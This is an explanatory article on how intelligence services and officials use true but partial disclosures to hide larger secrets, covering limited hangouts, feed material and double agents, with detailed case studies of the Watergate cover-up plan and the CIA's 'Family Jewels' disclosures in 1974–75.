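# Limited Hangouts, Chicken Feed and Dangled Agents: How Intelligence Services Use True Disclosures to Hide Larger Secrets

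## What are limited hangouts, chicken feed and dangled agents?

Limited hangouts, chicken feed and dangled agents are methods of deception that rely on true disclosures. An intelligence service, or an official under investigation, gives away a real but minor secret to be believed about a larger one. A limited hangout is a public admission of part of the truth, meant to end an inquiry before anyone finds the rest. Chicken feed, formally called feed material, is usually true, low-value information that a service passes to an opponent so that the opponent will believe the person who brings it. A dangle is a person whom a service puts in its opponent's way, hoping the opponent will recruit him, while he stays loyal to the service that sent him.

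These terms come from counterintelligence, the branch of intelligence that guards against foreign spy services. "Limited hangout" has since spread to politics and public relations, where it is usually an accusation.

### How the deception works

Suppose a government engineer sells missile designs to a foreign embassy and also pads his travel expenses. When auditors ask about unexplained cash in his account, he confesses to the padding and hands over the hotel bills he altered. After checking the bills against the hotels' records and finding the confession accurate, the auditors close the file, and he keeps selling the designs.

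The engineer's confession has the structure that all these practices share:

1. The holder of a large secret picks a smaller one that is true. The expenses fraud suits the engineer well, because it also explains the cash.
2. He discloses it where the other side can check it.
3. The check succeeds, and the other side begins to believe him as well as the particular thing he said.
4. He spends that belief. He may spend it on protecting the large secret, since satisfied investigators stop looking, or on a later lie, which the same people will now examine less closely.

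The auditors found that the man's statement was true and wrongly concluded that he was being candid. They checked the hotel bills but not whether there was anything else to find, which further work on the bills would not have shown.

Lying is harder than disclosing something true because a lie needs what officers call backstopping. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a compilation of mostly American official terms, defines this as setting up documents and people so that anyone who asks about a cover story gets answers that fit it. Any of these arrangements can fail. A true disclosure needs none of them, because real records, such as the hotels', already exist. The glossary also distinguishes denial from deception: "Denial hides the real and deception portrays the fake." By that definition, a limited hangout is mainly denial, though of an odd kind, since it hides something by saying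 more.

These practices are much harder to separate from honest but incomplete disclosure. A witness may forget something, never have known it, or announce early findings while the work continues. His statement can be word for word the same as a limited hangout. In a limited hangout, however, the speaker knows about the graver matter and has chosen his admission to stop people from reaching it. Outsiders seldom have direct evidence of what he knew or intended, so the charge is easy to make but hard to prove. A speaker who says openly that there is more he is not allowed to disclose is not using the technique, because he has left the inquiry open.

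### Officers, agents and doubles

Intelligence services distinguish their staff from the people their staff recruit. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines an agent as a person who spies on his own country, typically a foreigner working for the United States, and calls the CIA's own employees "officers". A case officer finds, assesses, recruits and manages agents. A case officer is also called a handler or, in the International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage*, a controller.

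The most careful account of the double agent is F. M. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, which appeared in the CIA's in-house journal *Studies in Intelligence* in the early 1960s. The CIA declassified it in the 1990s. Begoum defines a double agent as someone who works clandestinely for two services, gives at least one of them information about the other, and withholds significant information from one on the other's instructions. The definition also includes an agent who does not know he is a double, because a service is manipulating him so that the important facts stay hidden, but Begoum calls such an agent "an extremely rare bird".

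A double agent may hand over a great deal of accurate information, but he is a double because he withholds something on a service's instructions. Begoum excludes peddlers and fabricators, who trade in information or invent it, because they work for themselves and so are nobody's agents. A fabricator's reports are false and have no larger secret behind them, and once a service has found him out, it can warn its partners. American officials used to do this by issuing a "burn notice" that declared a source unreliable. A double agent's reports, however, may survive every check of their accuracy, because a service with real secrets to draw on has selected them.

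A penetration, or mole, differs from a double agent, who in Begoum's definition has an agent's relationship with both services. A mole is normally on the target's own staff and can therefore read its files, while a double mostly learns what his case officer lets slip and what he can infer from his assignments and equipment.

The public CIA glossary defines a double agent less precisely than Begoum does, as someone who works for one service and then joins a second, most often to spy on or mislead the first. This fits a turncoat but not a dangle, who deceives the second service on behalf of the first. Yet the glossary's own entry for "dangle" describes him as going on to work as a double agent for his own country. Begoum's definition is better because it covers both men.

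Begoum defines control as a case officer's capacity to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour by using physical or psychological leverage, or by hinting that he could. Control is a matter of degree. The opposing service always has some hold on a double agent too, if only because it gives him tasks. A controlled source claims to betray a service that in fact chooses or shapes his reports. But usage varies. In Grey Dynamics' *The Dangle Technique in the World of Espionage*, Rachele Momi reports that American military intelligence uses "controlled source" for what the CIA and FBI call a dangle, and that the Russians say "provocation".

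### Where double agents come from

Nearly every double-agent case, in Begoum's experience, starts in one of three ways, and the start affects everything that follows.

The agent may be a walk-in, a term that usually means anyone who volunteers to a foreign service without being approached by it. Begoum means, more narrowly, a person who says he already works for a hostile service and offers to turn against it. (If he telephones or writes, he is a "talk-in".) Begoum notes that some of these volunteers have been reliable and very valuable.

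A service may also catch an enemy agent and offer him work as a double. He agrees under open or implied threat, so a real change of loyalty is unlikely, though a few agents are relieved to be found out. His first employer may detect the arrangement and turn him back again, which makes him a "redoubled" agent. Begoum is critical of most such cases. Many of the men decline into "piston agents" or "mailmen", who change their attitudes each time they cross between the two sides, and running them amounts to unauthorised liaison with the enemy.

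The remaining kind is the provocation agent. Service A sends a man to Service B to say that he works for A and wants to change sides. He does work for A, and what he tells B about A may be true, but he hides the fact that A told him to make the offer. He probably also conceals a second means of contact with A, which Begoum calls "side-commo", such as another system of secret writing. He shows B one real channel to protect the hidden one, and from then on A sends through the revealed channel only what it wants B to read.

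Begoum describes a quieter variant, the "stake-out". Service A works out which local people service B would most like to recruit, recruits them first, and waits for B to approach them. The article does not use the word "dangle", but the CIA now defines a dangle as a person whom a service makes accessible so that a foreign agency will recruit him. That definition covers both agents who volunteer to the other service and agents who wait to be approached.

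An officer cannot tell a sincere walk-in from a provocation agent by looking, and both make the same offer in much the same words. Begoum lists questions that a service should answer before it takes anyone on. The first is "Has he told you everything?", and the two omissions to fear most are earlier ties to an intelligence service and side-commo (a secret channel of communication).

### Feed material, bona fides and collateral

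A double agent who brings nothing will not last, so the service that controls him has to give him information to pass on. The US Defense Department, as quoted by Momi, defines feed material as information that is "usually true but unimportant" and that a person passes to another service to maintain or raise his value to it. A 1960s synonym was "play material", which Mental Floss traces to Eric Ambler's 1969 thriller *The Intercom Conspiracy*. Wiswesser (2026), a former senior CIA operations officer writing in the column *The Kremlin Files*, defines feed material more broadly, as material that may be true, false or mixed.

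The term "feed material" covers two things that Begoum names separately. *Build-up material* raises the agent's standing with the opponent. *Deception material* is what the service wants the opponent to believe, and it usually comes later, once the agent is trusted enough for it to be believed. The deception may concern the service itself, including the fact that it controls the agent, or the intentions of the whole government. Begoum adds that build-up material should not go beyond what the agent could plausibly know. It can still be important, and by Begoum's account Soviet services would give up valuable information to establish an important double agent.

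An agent's standing depends on his bona fides, the evidence that he is who he says he is and is not under hostile control. Official definitions tend to cover only identity. In the *Counterintelligence Glossary* the term means, among other things, a determination that a person is who he claims to be, and the CIA's glossary refers to proof of a claimed identity. That test is enough to catch an impostor, but a good dangle will pass it, since his name, rank and access may all be genuine. Control is covered separately under "asset validation", which examines a source's authenticity and reliability and the degree of control that "the case officer or others have" over him. American guidance treats validation as continuing for as long as the relationship does.

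Valuable information does not prove that a volunteer is genuine either. Begoum imagines a volunteer who reveals something so sensitive that his service would surely never give it away just to make him credible. Even then, he may be telling the truth or he may be a provocation.

Collateral, which is information from an independent channel, can help a service check a source. Begoum would accept candidates whom a service should otherwise reject out of hand, provided that the service has or will get an independent view of both the man and the case, perhaps from another operation. If the opponent also controls the second channel, agreement between the two proves nothing. A service can also create its own checks. In a barium meal, it plants a distinctive piece of information and watches where it turns up. In a canary trap, it gives each suspect a slightly different version of a text, so that a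 leaked copy identifies the leaker.

### Two audiences

A limited hangout is meant for the public, a court, a legislature or the press, while feed material is meant for an opposing intelligence service. Both follow the same four steps, but the two kinds of audience want different things, and the deceiver must seek different things from each.

Members of a public inquiry have other business, and an admission that accounts for the known facts gives them a reason to stop. A limited hangout is therefore meant to satisfy their curiosity once, in public. A service running a double agent needs its opponent to stay curious and to keep coming back with more questions and more trust, sometimes for years. It also deals in secret with professionals who expect deception and may have information from other sources that the service doesn't know about. However, an opposing service can't compel witnesses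 and documents, as a parliament can.

Double agents are sometimes also useful at home. Wiswesser writes that in the Russian services they generate statistics and success stories for political superiors, so a case may be worth running even if it is of little use against the enemy.

### Marchetti's definition

The best-known definition of the limited hangout comes from Victor Marchetti, who left the CIA in 1969 after fourteen years and became one of its prominent critics. He called it "spy jargon for a favorite and frequently used gimmick of the clandestine professionals". When these professionals can no longer rely on secrecy or a false cover story, he wrote, they admit or even volunteer some of the truth but still "withhold the key and damaging facts in the case". He added that the public is usually so intrigued by the new information that it never thinks to ask for more.

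This passage comes from a disreputable source, an article of 14 August 1978 in the *Spotlight*, the weekly of the far-right and antisemitic Liberty Lobby. The article claimed that the CIA was about to stage a limited hangout before the House committee investigating President Kennedy's assassination, by "admitting" that its former officer E. Howard Hunt had taken part in the killing. The supposed evidence was a 1966 CIA memorandum placing Hunt in Dallas. Hunt sued. Judge Henderson (1983) reproduced the passage at length in *Hunt v. Liberty Lobby*, and a footnote to the opinion gives the House committee's finding that the rumour of such a memorandum "was not founded on fact".

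Hunt won $650,000 from a first jury, lost the award on appeal because of a faulty jury instruction, and lost the retrial. The last verdict, which Judge Kravitch upheld in 1987, does not show that the story was true. A juror told the Associated Press that the panel had seen no evidence of malice, which concerns the publisher's state of mind (*Jury says Hunt not libeled in article about JFK plot*, *Philadelphia Inquirer*, 1985). In the earlier appeal, the publisher had not even contested the finding that the article was false. Litwin (2025), in *Should We Believe Victor Marchetti?, Part Two*, calls the memorandum story a hoax. He also shows that a later writer mistook a copy of the article for a leaked analysis. The copy is in the government's Kennedy assassination files, which list the CIA as its originator, but its first page is stamped as a plaintiff's exhibit.

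The definition is one former official's account of his colleagues' slang, and Marchetti had worked in analysis, budgeting and the deputy director's office, not in clandestine operations. It describes the tactic clearly enough to be useful, but he based his claim that the public "usually" loses interest only on his reading of an earlier Senate inquiry. His article also shows how someone can apply the idea too broadly. He announced in advance that the coming disclosures would be sensational "but only superficially so", and by that standard almost anything the committee revealed could count as part of the cover-up. Marchetti did not coin the phrase, which President Nixon's aides had used in a recorded White House meeting in March 1973.

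## How did Watergate's "modified limited hangout" come about, and why did it fail?

The phrase comes from a meeting on the afternoon of 22 March 1973, when President Nixon and four men close to him planned a written report on Watergate that would look complete but leave out most of what they knew. The four were John Dean, the White House counsel; H. R. Haldeman, the chief of staff; John Ehrlichman, who ran domestic policy; and John Mitchell, a former Attorney General who had managed Nixon's 1972 campaign. They never used the report. Less than six weeks later, Haldeman and Ehrlichman resigned and Nixon dismissed Dean, who was by then talking to prosecutors.

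On 17 June 1972, police arrested five men in the Democratic National Committee's offices in Washington's Watergate building. One of them was James McCord, the security chief of Nixon's re-election committee. Gordon Liddy, a lawyer for the committee, had run the operation with Howard Hunt, the former CIA officer who would later sue over Marchetti's article. Nixon's staff and campaign officials then tried to limit the case to those seven men. Jeb Magruder, the campaign's deputy director, lied to the grand jury, the panel that decides on criminal charges. Others raised cash for the defendants' lawyers and living costs. Nixon won re-election in November. In January 1973, Hunt and four of the burglars pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted McCord and Liddy. The judge, John Sirica, said openly that he doubted the whole story had come out. In February the Senate set up an investigating committee under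 Sam Ervin.

Nixon's hidden microphones recorded the planning that followed. Published transcripts of the tapes differ, sometimes in important words. History News Network's *The Disputed Nixon-Dean Watergate Transcript* describes one dispute over whether a historian's book merged two conversations from 16 March. The best text for the 22 March meeting is the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript, an exhibit from the criminal trial of Mitchell and others. The library also publishes the trial exhibits for 21 March and the special prosecutor's transcripts for 20 March.

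### The options

Nixon had been considering disclosure for more than a week. On 13 March he asked Dean whether it was too late to take "the hang-out road", meaning full disclosure. Dean thought it was, because there was "a certain domino situation", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Comparison of White House and Judiciary Committee Transcripts* (1974). A Nixon Presidential Library transcript shows that by 17 March Nixon was suggesting "a very general statement" for Senator Ervin instead.

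On the evening of 20 March, Nixon pressed the idea on Haldeman and Dean. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript, Haldeman passed on Dean's worry that if they told even their own supporters that this was all there was, and one more thing came out, they would be "even more sunk". Dean then told Nixon by telephone that the longer he worked on a letter to the Senate, the more trouble he saw in answering its questions. He favoured "a stonewall, with lots of noises that we are always willing to cooperate". Nixon feared that a flat refusal would look like contempt for Congress and the public. In the library's transcript of the call, he asks for a "complete statement" but tells Dean to "make it very incomplete". He had in mind a list of denials, name by name.

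The next morning Dean gave Nixon the fuller briefing he had asked to give. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript, he said there was a "cancer" close to the Presidency, and it was growing because the defendants were blackmailing the White House and more people would have to commit perjury. Hunt wanted over $120,000 before Sirica sentenced him that Friday, or he would talk about the "seamy things" he had done for Ehrlichman. The worst that Dean knew of was a burglary at the office of the psychiatrist treating Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

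That morning, and again in the late afternoon with Ehrlichman present, they went through the ways out:

- They could keep paying and keep quiet. Dean put the price at a million dollars over two years, and Nixon said he knew where to get it in cash. But the demands would continue from prison, and Dean doubted that Nixon could ever deliver the clemency Hunt expected.
- They could ask for a new grand jury and arrange immunity for some witnesses. Dean thought that some people would still go to jail, perhaps himself included. Ehrlichman spoke of "awful opportunities for indictment".
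- A panel of Justice Department officials could question everyone in the White House and promise not to prosecute. Haldeman expected people to call this "a super cover-up".
- Dean could write a report. Ehrlichman thought that "a fairly credible document" would have the effect of "trimming the scope" of the Senate hearings.

Nixon had already explained the reasoning behind the last of these. When Dean said he might be charged with obstructing justice, Nixon answered that it was sometimes a good idea to give investigators "something, and then they don't want the bigger fish then". He was describing the limited hangout as plainly as Marchetti did five years later.

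Dean was not persuaded. In the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript of the afternoon meeting, he calls the written statement "the temporary answer" because it would do nothing about Hunt. A report saying there was little to find could hold up only if Hunt kept silent, so the payments had to continue. Hunt's lawyer received $75,000 a few hours after the morning meeting, according to grand jury testimony cited in Time's *Watergate*.

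### The Dean report

By the afternoon of 22 March the report had two parts, and Dean had drafted only the easier one. It dealt with Donald Segretti, whom Nixon's appointments secretary, Dwight Chapin, had recruited to play tricks on Democratic candidates. Two days earlier, Haldeman had told Nixon that he was ready to admit he had known about the recruitment and did not think this would hurt the President. The Segretti story was the small true secret in the limited hangout, and newspapers already had much of it.

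In the other part, on Watergate itself, Dean would say that he had read the FBI's records and the grand jury testimony and had found that various members of the White House staff were not involved. Nixon wanted it "very general", because a specific report would incriminate particular people. Haldeman pointed out that it had to deal only with the White House and not with the campaign. That limit would have protected Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Nixon himself, but not Magruder or his superior, Mitchell. The report would mention the payments only in passing, if at all. Ehrlichman proposed to say, if Hunt revealed the Ellsberg burglary, that Hunt had exceeded his instructions and that the White House had stopped him.

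On the 21st, Ehrlichman had tried out a statement of this kind, that nobody in the White House had known of the Watergate burglary, planned it or helped with it. "And it happens to be true," he said, "as for that transaction." Nixon laughed and agreed. Even this was doubtful, because Dean had told Nixon that same morning that he thought Gordon Strachan, an assistant of Haldeman's, did know. Dean had also said that after the arrests he was under fairly clear instructions "not to really investigate this", so the report would have summarised an inquiry that hardly existed.

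They meant to offer Ervin's committee the document in exchange for concessions on the hearings. Mitchell hoped for a shorter list of witnesses, and the group wanted them to testify in closed session. Dean would not testify at all, because the senators would already have, in Nixon's words, "everything Dean knows". Nixon said of Dean's own evidence, "we give them some of it--not give them all of it".

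Ehrlichman also considered what would happen if "some corner of this thing comes unstuck". Nixon could then say that he had relied on the report, call the new facts a surprise, and start dismissing people. Nobody in the room said so, but this would have made Dean the lawyer who misled the President.

Late in the meeting Nixon asked whether they wanted to go this route now and "let it hang out, so to speak". Dean began to say that it wasn't really that. Haldeman said, "It's a limited hang out," and Dean repeated the phrase. Ehrlichman then said, "It's a modified limited hang out." He did not explain the modification. He may have meant that the report would go to the committee and not to the press, since Nixon replied that the only question was whether the thing hung out publicly or privately. Dean said that what mattered most was "getting you up above and away from it". When Nixon asked why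 they were now considering an idea they had earlier rejected, Dean answered, to laughter, "The lack of alternatives, or a body."

### How the plan came apart

McCord undid the plan with a letter to Sirica, which he wrote on 19 March and delivered the next day, before Nixon and his aides had finished making the plan. Nixon had some warning. On the 20th he and Haldeman discussed whether McCord might talk to stay out of jail, and on the 21st Dean told Nixon that McCord was not taking money and so was "not a bought man right now". Sirica read the letter aloud in court on 23 March. In it, McCord alleged that the defendants had come under political pressure to plead guilty and stay silent, that witnesses had committed perjury, and that the trial had not identified everyone involved.

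Sirica then gave Hunt and the four burglars who had pleaded guilty provisional sentences of 35 to 40 years. He told them that the final terms would depend partly on whether they cooperated with the grand jury and Ervin's committee. Dean had predicted this tactic two days earlier, including the provisional sentences.

Dean went to Camp David, the President's country retreat, to write the report, but never delivered it. He hired a criminal lawyer and began cooperating with prosecutors in early April. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript, Haldeman had told Nixon on the morning of 22 March that they had to keep Magruder steady unless they decided to throw him "to the wolves", and that Magruder, unlike Liddy, would not enjoy prison. Later in April, Magruder confessed to perjury and, Time reports, disclosed what Mitchell and Dean had done. The resignations and Dean's dismissal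 followed on 30 April.

In June Ervin's committee questioned Dean on television for most of a week. He described Nixon's part in the cover-up, Haldeman and Ehrlichman contradicted him, and viewers had to decide whom to believe. Dean also said he suspected that Nixon had recorded one of their talks. The White House, hoping to discredit him, had sent the committee an account of his conversations with Nixon so detailed that staff investigators wondered where it came from. On 13 July they asked Alexander Butterfield, a former assistant of Haldeman's, who told them about the taping system. He testified about it publicly three days later.

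The special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, and the Ervin committee both issued subpoenas for evidence. Nixon refused to comply and had Cox dismissed in October. The outcry was so great that Nixon agreed within days to surrender the recordings Cox had demanded, including the one from 22 March.

### The edited transcripts of April 1974

Nixon tried partial disclosure again the following spring, this time in public. According to Watergate.info, the House of Representatives had voted 410 to 4 to have its Judiciary Committee investigate whether to impeach him. In April 1974 the committee subpoenaed tapes of 42 more conversations. Nixon kept the tapes. On 30 April he instead released more than 1,200 pages of transcripts edited by his staff, after telling the country on television that they included everything relevant to his own role.

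This was a limited hangout on a grand scale, and an expensive one, since the pages contained a great deal that damaged him. Its weakness was that the committee's staff had recordings of eight of the conversations and could make transcripts of their own. They published these on 9 July. The comparison that the House Judiciary Committee printed sets the two versions side by side:

| Conversation | White House version | Committee version |
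|---|---|---|
| 13 March, Nixon on full disclosure | "The hang-out road (inaudible)" | "The hang-out road's going to have to be rejected" |
| 21 March, Nixon on possible charges against his aides | "we would have to (unintelligible) some of the men" | "We'd have to shed it in order to contain it again" |
| 22 March, Nixon on using "flexibility" over which witnesses to allow | "in order to get off the coverup line" | "in order to get on with the coverup plan" |
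| 22 March, the name of the plan | Dean: "It's not an absolute hang out" | Ehrlichman: "It's a modified limited hang out" |

So the White House edition did not contain the phrase for which the meeting is now famous.

The committee drew no conclusion about why the versions differed. Mishearing could account for some of the changes, because the recordings are poor and even careful listeners disagree. On 21 March, for instance, Dean told Nixon that Mitchell knew of Hunt's demand for money. In the White House version, Nixon asks, "Are they going to do something?" The committee's staff could make out only "do something", while the trial exhibit has "We have to do something."

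A full stop in the White House transcript even made Nixon look worse. When he discusses Hunt's money, the transcript has an expletive and then "get it" as a complete sentence. Time printed just those words and thought they might be the most impeachable offence in the transcript. The committee's staff heard the sentence continue, "get it in a, in a way that", and become a question about who should speak to Hunt. But they also heard Nixon say, moments earlier, that his aides had better get the matter done "but fast", two words that are not in the White House version.

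The largest gap, which poor sound cannot explain, is in the White House transcript of 22 March. It stopped before the end of the meeting, and the missing part fills about five pages of the committee's comparison. In that part, Nixon praised Dean for having "put the fires out" before the election. He told Mitchell, "I want you all to stonewall it," and said that people could plead the Fifth Amendment (the right not to testify against oneself), "cover-up or anything else", if it would "save the plan". He then said he would prefer "the other way", because leaks would produce a worse story than disclosure. That last remark might have helped Nixon, so the cut may not have been made only to flatter him. But it also removed his explicit approval of a cover-up from what he had presented as a full account.

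On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to give up the remaining tapes. On one, recorded on 23 June 1972, six days after the break-in, he approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. The tape's release led him to resign on 9 August.

### Why did it fail?

So many people knew the secret that a leak was likely sooner or later, but that doesn't explain why the cover-up broke in March. Dean's list on 21 March included the burglars, several of their lawyers, two lawyers at the re-election committee, some of the wives and a number of secretaries. Many of them had known for months, yet the secret had lasted through an election and a trial.

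By March, each of them had more to lose by staying silent. Dean told Nixon that everybody was "starting to watch out for their own behind" and that Colson, a former White House aide, and Herbert Kalmbach, who had raised some of the money, had hired lawyers. Haldeman complained on the 20th of "being tarred in order to protect some other people", because a full account of the Segretti business might have cleared him but also led to Watergate. The report would have sharpened these conflicts. A partial disclosure has to stop somewhere, and whoever stands just beyond that point has a reason to tell the rest. Magruder was in that position, and Dean was too, in a different way, because his name would be on the report if it turned out to be false.

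These men's interests diverged largely because investigators could compel evidence and the men feared prison, so the two causes are hard to separate. Without the grand jury and Sirica's sentences, Hunt could have gone on taking the money and Magruder could have kept to his story.

McCord is a partial exception. He wrote before Sirica had sentenced anyone, although he knew a long term was likely, and he had already stopped taking the money that kept others quiet.

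The tapes contributed less to the first failure than their fame suggests, since Nixon's closest aides had gone by 30 April 1973, eleven weeks before Butterfield publicly revealed the taping system. The recordings proved decisive in establishing Nixon's own conduct, for which the evidence had been mainly Dean's word, and in letting the committee check the edited transcripts. Nixon held on to the tapes for as long as he could, and investigators needed subpoenas and court rulings to get them.

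Watergate cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because all of them were present at once. It also cannot show that limited hangouts usually fail, because the Dean report never reached Ervin and nobody found out whether the senators would have settled for it. The evidence is available only because the cover-up collapsed. Without the investigations that followed, Nixon would have had no reason to let anyone hear his conversations of 20 to 22 March. If McCord had kept silent and Ervin had agreed to closed hearings, the Dean report might still pass for the White House's honest account of the affair.

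## Were the CIA's "Family Jewels" disclosures a limited hangout?

Unlike the Dean report, the CIA's disclosures of 1974 and 1975 reached investigators. They drew on the "Family Jewels", a file of possible misdeeds that CIA staff compiled in 1973. Former officials and historians still disagree about how candid the disclosures were. On balance, they were not a limited hangout, although William Colby, the director who made them, tried more than once to achieve the effect of one, and the White House tried harder than he did.

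### How the file came to exist

In May 1973 James Schlesinger, the new Director of Central Intelligence, learned that the CIA had helped Howard Hunt with his work for the White House. Schlesinger had thought his staff had already told him everything about Watergate. Colby, who then ran clandestine operations, said in an interview the CIA recorded in 1988 that Schlesinger wanted to know "where these time bombs are". On 9 May Schlesinger signed an order, which Colby had drafted, telling senior officers to report any past or present activity that might lie outside the agency's legal charter, which barred it from spying inside the United States.

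China Daily's *The CIA released hundreds of heavily censored documents* (2007) quotes Thomas Blanton, who later campaigned for the file's release, comparing the result to the CIA's top officers "all going into the confessional". But the officers were reporting to their own director, and Colby said the plan was to find these things out, "keep it to ourselves", and then correct them. Nixon named Colby as Schlesinger's successor at about the same time, so Colby inherited the file and wrote the directives that banned the practices in it.

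The file ran to 693 pages, according to the National Security Archive (2007), a private institute at George Washington University that obtains and publishes declassified records. The CIA gave the institute a 702-page version on 26 June 2007, fifteen years after it had asked. Almost a third of the file is duplicates, blank pages, dividers and press cuttings, which leaves about 500 pages of substance, according to the CIA's chief historian, Robarge (2024), in *US Intelligence, Domestic Surveillance, and the Time of Troubles*. The main subjects are:

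- the opening of mail to and from the Soviet Union and China (in New York, the CIA opened more than 215,000 letters in 21 years);
- MHCHAOS, a search for foreign backing behind the protests against the Vietnam War, which produced an index of 300,000 names;
- wiretaps on journalists, surveillance of others, and break-ins aimed at former employees;
- the three-year confinement of a Soviet defector, Yuri Nosenko;
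- the agency's contacts with Hunt, who had once asked it for a lock picker;
- the use of a gangster, Johnny Roselli, in a plot to kill Fidel Castro, and a plan to poison the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba.

Some of the rest is trivial. One memo concerns the disposal of the National Security Council's classified rubbish.

The file was incomplete from the start, so a director could hand over every page in good faith and still leave out a great deal. Schlesinger had asked about breaches of the charter, so his officers wrote almost entirely about Americans and events inside the United States. Robarge finds almost nothing important on purely foreign operations and, apart from the Roselli affair, only passing references to assassination plots and drug tests. The officers were also reporting on their own departments. According to one memo, Carl Duckett, the head of science and technology, thought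 the director would be "ill-advised" to say he knew of the agency's drug experiments.

Colby later made the file sound worse than it was, an odd mistake for a man whom critics accuse of playing things down. In his memoirs he described "bizarre and tragic" drug cases and a secret annex on assassinations, which Robarge counts among the "misstatements" that other writers have repeated.

### From private briefings to the front page

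Colby first disclosed the material privately, in 1973, to the members of Congress who oversaw the CIA. Representative Lucien Nedzi went through it in detail and suggested publishing it to get "the catharsis out of the way". Colby told him that would be a disaster and assured him that nothing of the kind was still going on. Senator Stuart Symington listened and thanked Colby. Neither Colby nor Schlesinger told the White House. By Colby's account, Nedzi had heard most of the story, so the confession was fairly full, but Colby made it to very few people, which kept everyone else in ignorance for another year and a half.

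In March 1974 the head of the clandestine service objected to any public discussion of the agency's work. William Colby, the CIA director, replied that there were "bad secrets", which an aggressive press was right to expose; old "non-secrets" that the CIA should gradually release; and "good secrets" that needed better protection than they were getting. The National Security Archive's *CIA History of DCI William Colby Finally Qualifies as "Non-Secret"* (2011) quotes the exchange from an internal CIA history.

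In December 1974 Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* told Colby he had a story bigger than the My Lai massacre, which he had also uncovered. Colby tried to play it down, saying that over 25 years the agency had done "a few little things" that were slightly over the line. Hersh took this as confirmation, and on 22 December he reported a "massive, illegal" operation against the antiwar movement. Richard Helms, who had run the CIA before Schlesinger, was sure that Colby was Hersh's original source. Robarge writes that the source is still unknown.

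This was the closest Colby came to a limited hangout with the press. He admitted something small and true, hoping Hersh would write less. His summary is hard to reconcile with the 215,000 letters the CIA had opened. Hersh had not asked about assassinations, and Colby did not mention them.

He did raise them with the government. Within days he sent President Gerald Ford a report based on the file, which confirmed the operations Hersh had found. On 31 December he and the CIA's general counsel gave the Justice Department a list of 18 matters that raised legal questions. The list included the confinement of Nosenko, which might count as kidnapping, and plots against Castro, Lumumba and Rafael Trujillo, the Dominican dictator. He briefed Ford in person on 3 January 1975. The next day Henry Kissinger, who was both Secretary of State and national security adviser, told Ford that the release of CIA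 secrets was "worse than the days of McCarthyism".

Colby had held the file for well over a year when he went to the prosecutors, and he went only after Hersh's article appeared. But someone staging a limited hangout would have withheld the most serious item, and Colby gave it to the prosecutors with the rest.

### How the assassination plots became public

President Ford let the secret out himself. On 4 January he had set up a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to examine the CIA's activities inside the United States, partly to forestall an inquiry by Congress. Later that month he told visiting newspaper editors that he wanted to keep the investigation away from sensitive subjects such as assassinations. The editors had agreed not to print what he said, but Daniel Schorr of CBS heard about it and went to see Colby.

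Schorr said he understood from the President that there had been assassinations "in this country". Colby answered, "not in this country", and stopped. He explained in 1988 that he answered exactly the question a journalist had asked. Another reporter had once asked him whether the CIA was raising a Soviet submarine in the Atlantic, and Colby called that absolutely false, because the submarine was in the Pacific. Both answers were literally accurate, but he chose them to mislead. Each used a narrow truth to protect a larger secret, though in Schorr's case only briefly.

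Rockefeller tried to limit his commission to asking whether Cuba had played a part in President Kennedy's death, but his fellow commissioners, including Ronald Reagan, outvoted him. The staff director, David Belin, then wrote most of an account of the plots against Castro, although the CIA was slow to provide papers and Kissinger provided few. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that White House officials persuaded Belin to cancel a press conference about his findings, and then removed the whole 86-page section from the report. The commission's public affairs director had warned that the omission would look like a cover-up.

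Dick Cheney, then a deputy assistant to the President, led the editing of the rest. The commissioners had called various activities unlawful, but his edit generally said that agencies had exceeded their statutory authority. The commissioners had also wanted CIA employees who doubted the propriety of a White House request to go to the director or the inspector general. The edited version told them to question only requests that came outside the approved channel, and to go only to the director. The Rockefeller Commission (1975) report, published that June, still described some CIA operations as "plainly unlawful". But its last chapter, the only one on assassination, dealt with allegations about Kennedy's death.

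The White House had suppressed the finding but could not make people forget the subject. The draft report had mentioned that Ford wanted the assassination material for himself, and the press already knew what was missing. Under pressure, Ford promised to pass the material to the Senate.

### What the committees obtained

The Senate had set up its own inquiry in January 1975 under Frank Church, and it had to negotiate for access to almost everything. According to the National Security Archive's *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe* (2015), handwritten White House notes on one of Church's early requests marked 11 of 20 special studies for refusal, including a review of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The Family Jewels were also off limits at first, except for a related study by the inspector general.

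A CIA memorandum of 25 March sorted the agency's papers into four levels. Investigators would get only briefings about the most sensitive, including messages to and from presidents. They could read the next group, the "fondling files", at the agency that owned them. They would receive the third group with passages removed and the least sensitive papers in full. Officials also wrote short abstracts of long reports, so that they could say they had answered a request without giving much away. Committee staff had to sign secrecy agreements. In return, Colby released CIA employees from their secrecy oaths when they dealt with the committee. This was a real concession, because witnesses could now give the senators information that wasn't in the documents.

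Two of the White House's ideas came close to a planned limited hangout. At a February meeting that Colby attended, officials discussed giving the committees secret documents in the hope that someone would leak them. The leak would justify refusing to provide more. In May, Ford's lawyer wrote that Colby's briefing on covert operations should persuade Church and the senior Republican, John Tower, to "impose limitations on the further investigation". Colby was to speak only in general terms, from a text the White House had checked.

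The plan failed. The Rockefeller staff's files gave a head start to Church's investigators looking into the assassination plots, who took more than 8,000 pages of evidence from 75 witnesses. On 31 October Ford asked Church to keep the resulting report secret. The committee refused and published it on 20 November, after the Senate met in closed session and failed to stop it. According to Robarge, the committee eventually collected 110,000 pages of documents and conducted more than 800 interviews. The CIA's introduction to the 1988 interviews says that Colby also delivered the Family Jewels to Congress.

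The House inquiry went worse. Nedzi was its first chairman, but in June 1975 the *New York Times* revealed that Colby had briefed him two years earlier, and his fellow Democrats rebelled. Otis Pike replaced him. The CIA historian Haines (1998) recounts in *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* that Pike would not let the agency set terms for his access and insisted that his committee could declassify documents itself. After the committee released part of a CIA summary about the 1973 Middle East war and subpoenaed records on Vietnam, Ford stopped giving the committee classified papers. He resumed two weeks later, when Pike accepted that the President would decide disputes over publication.

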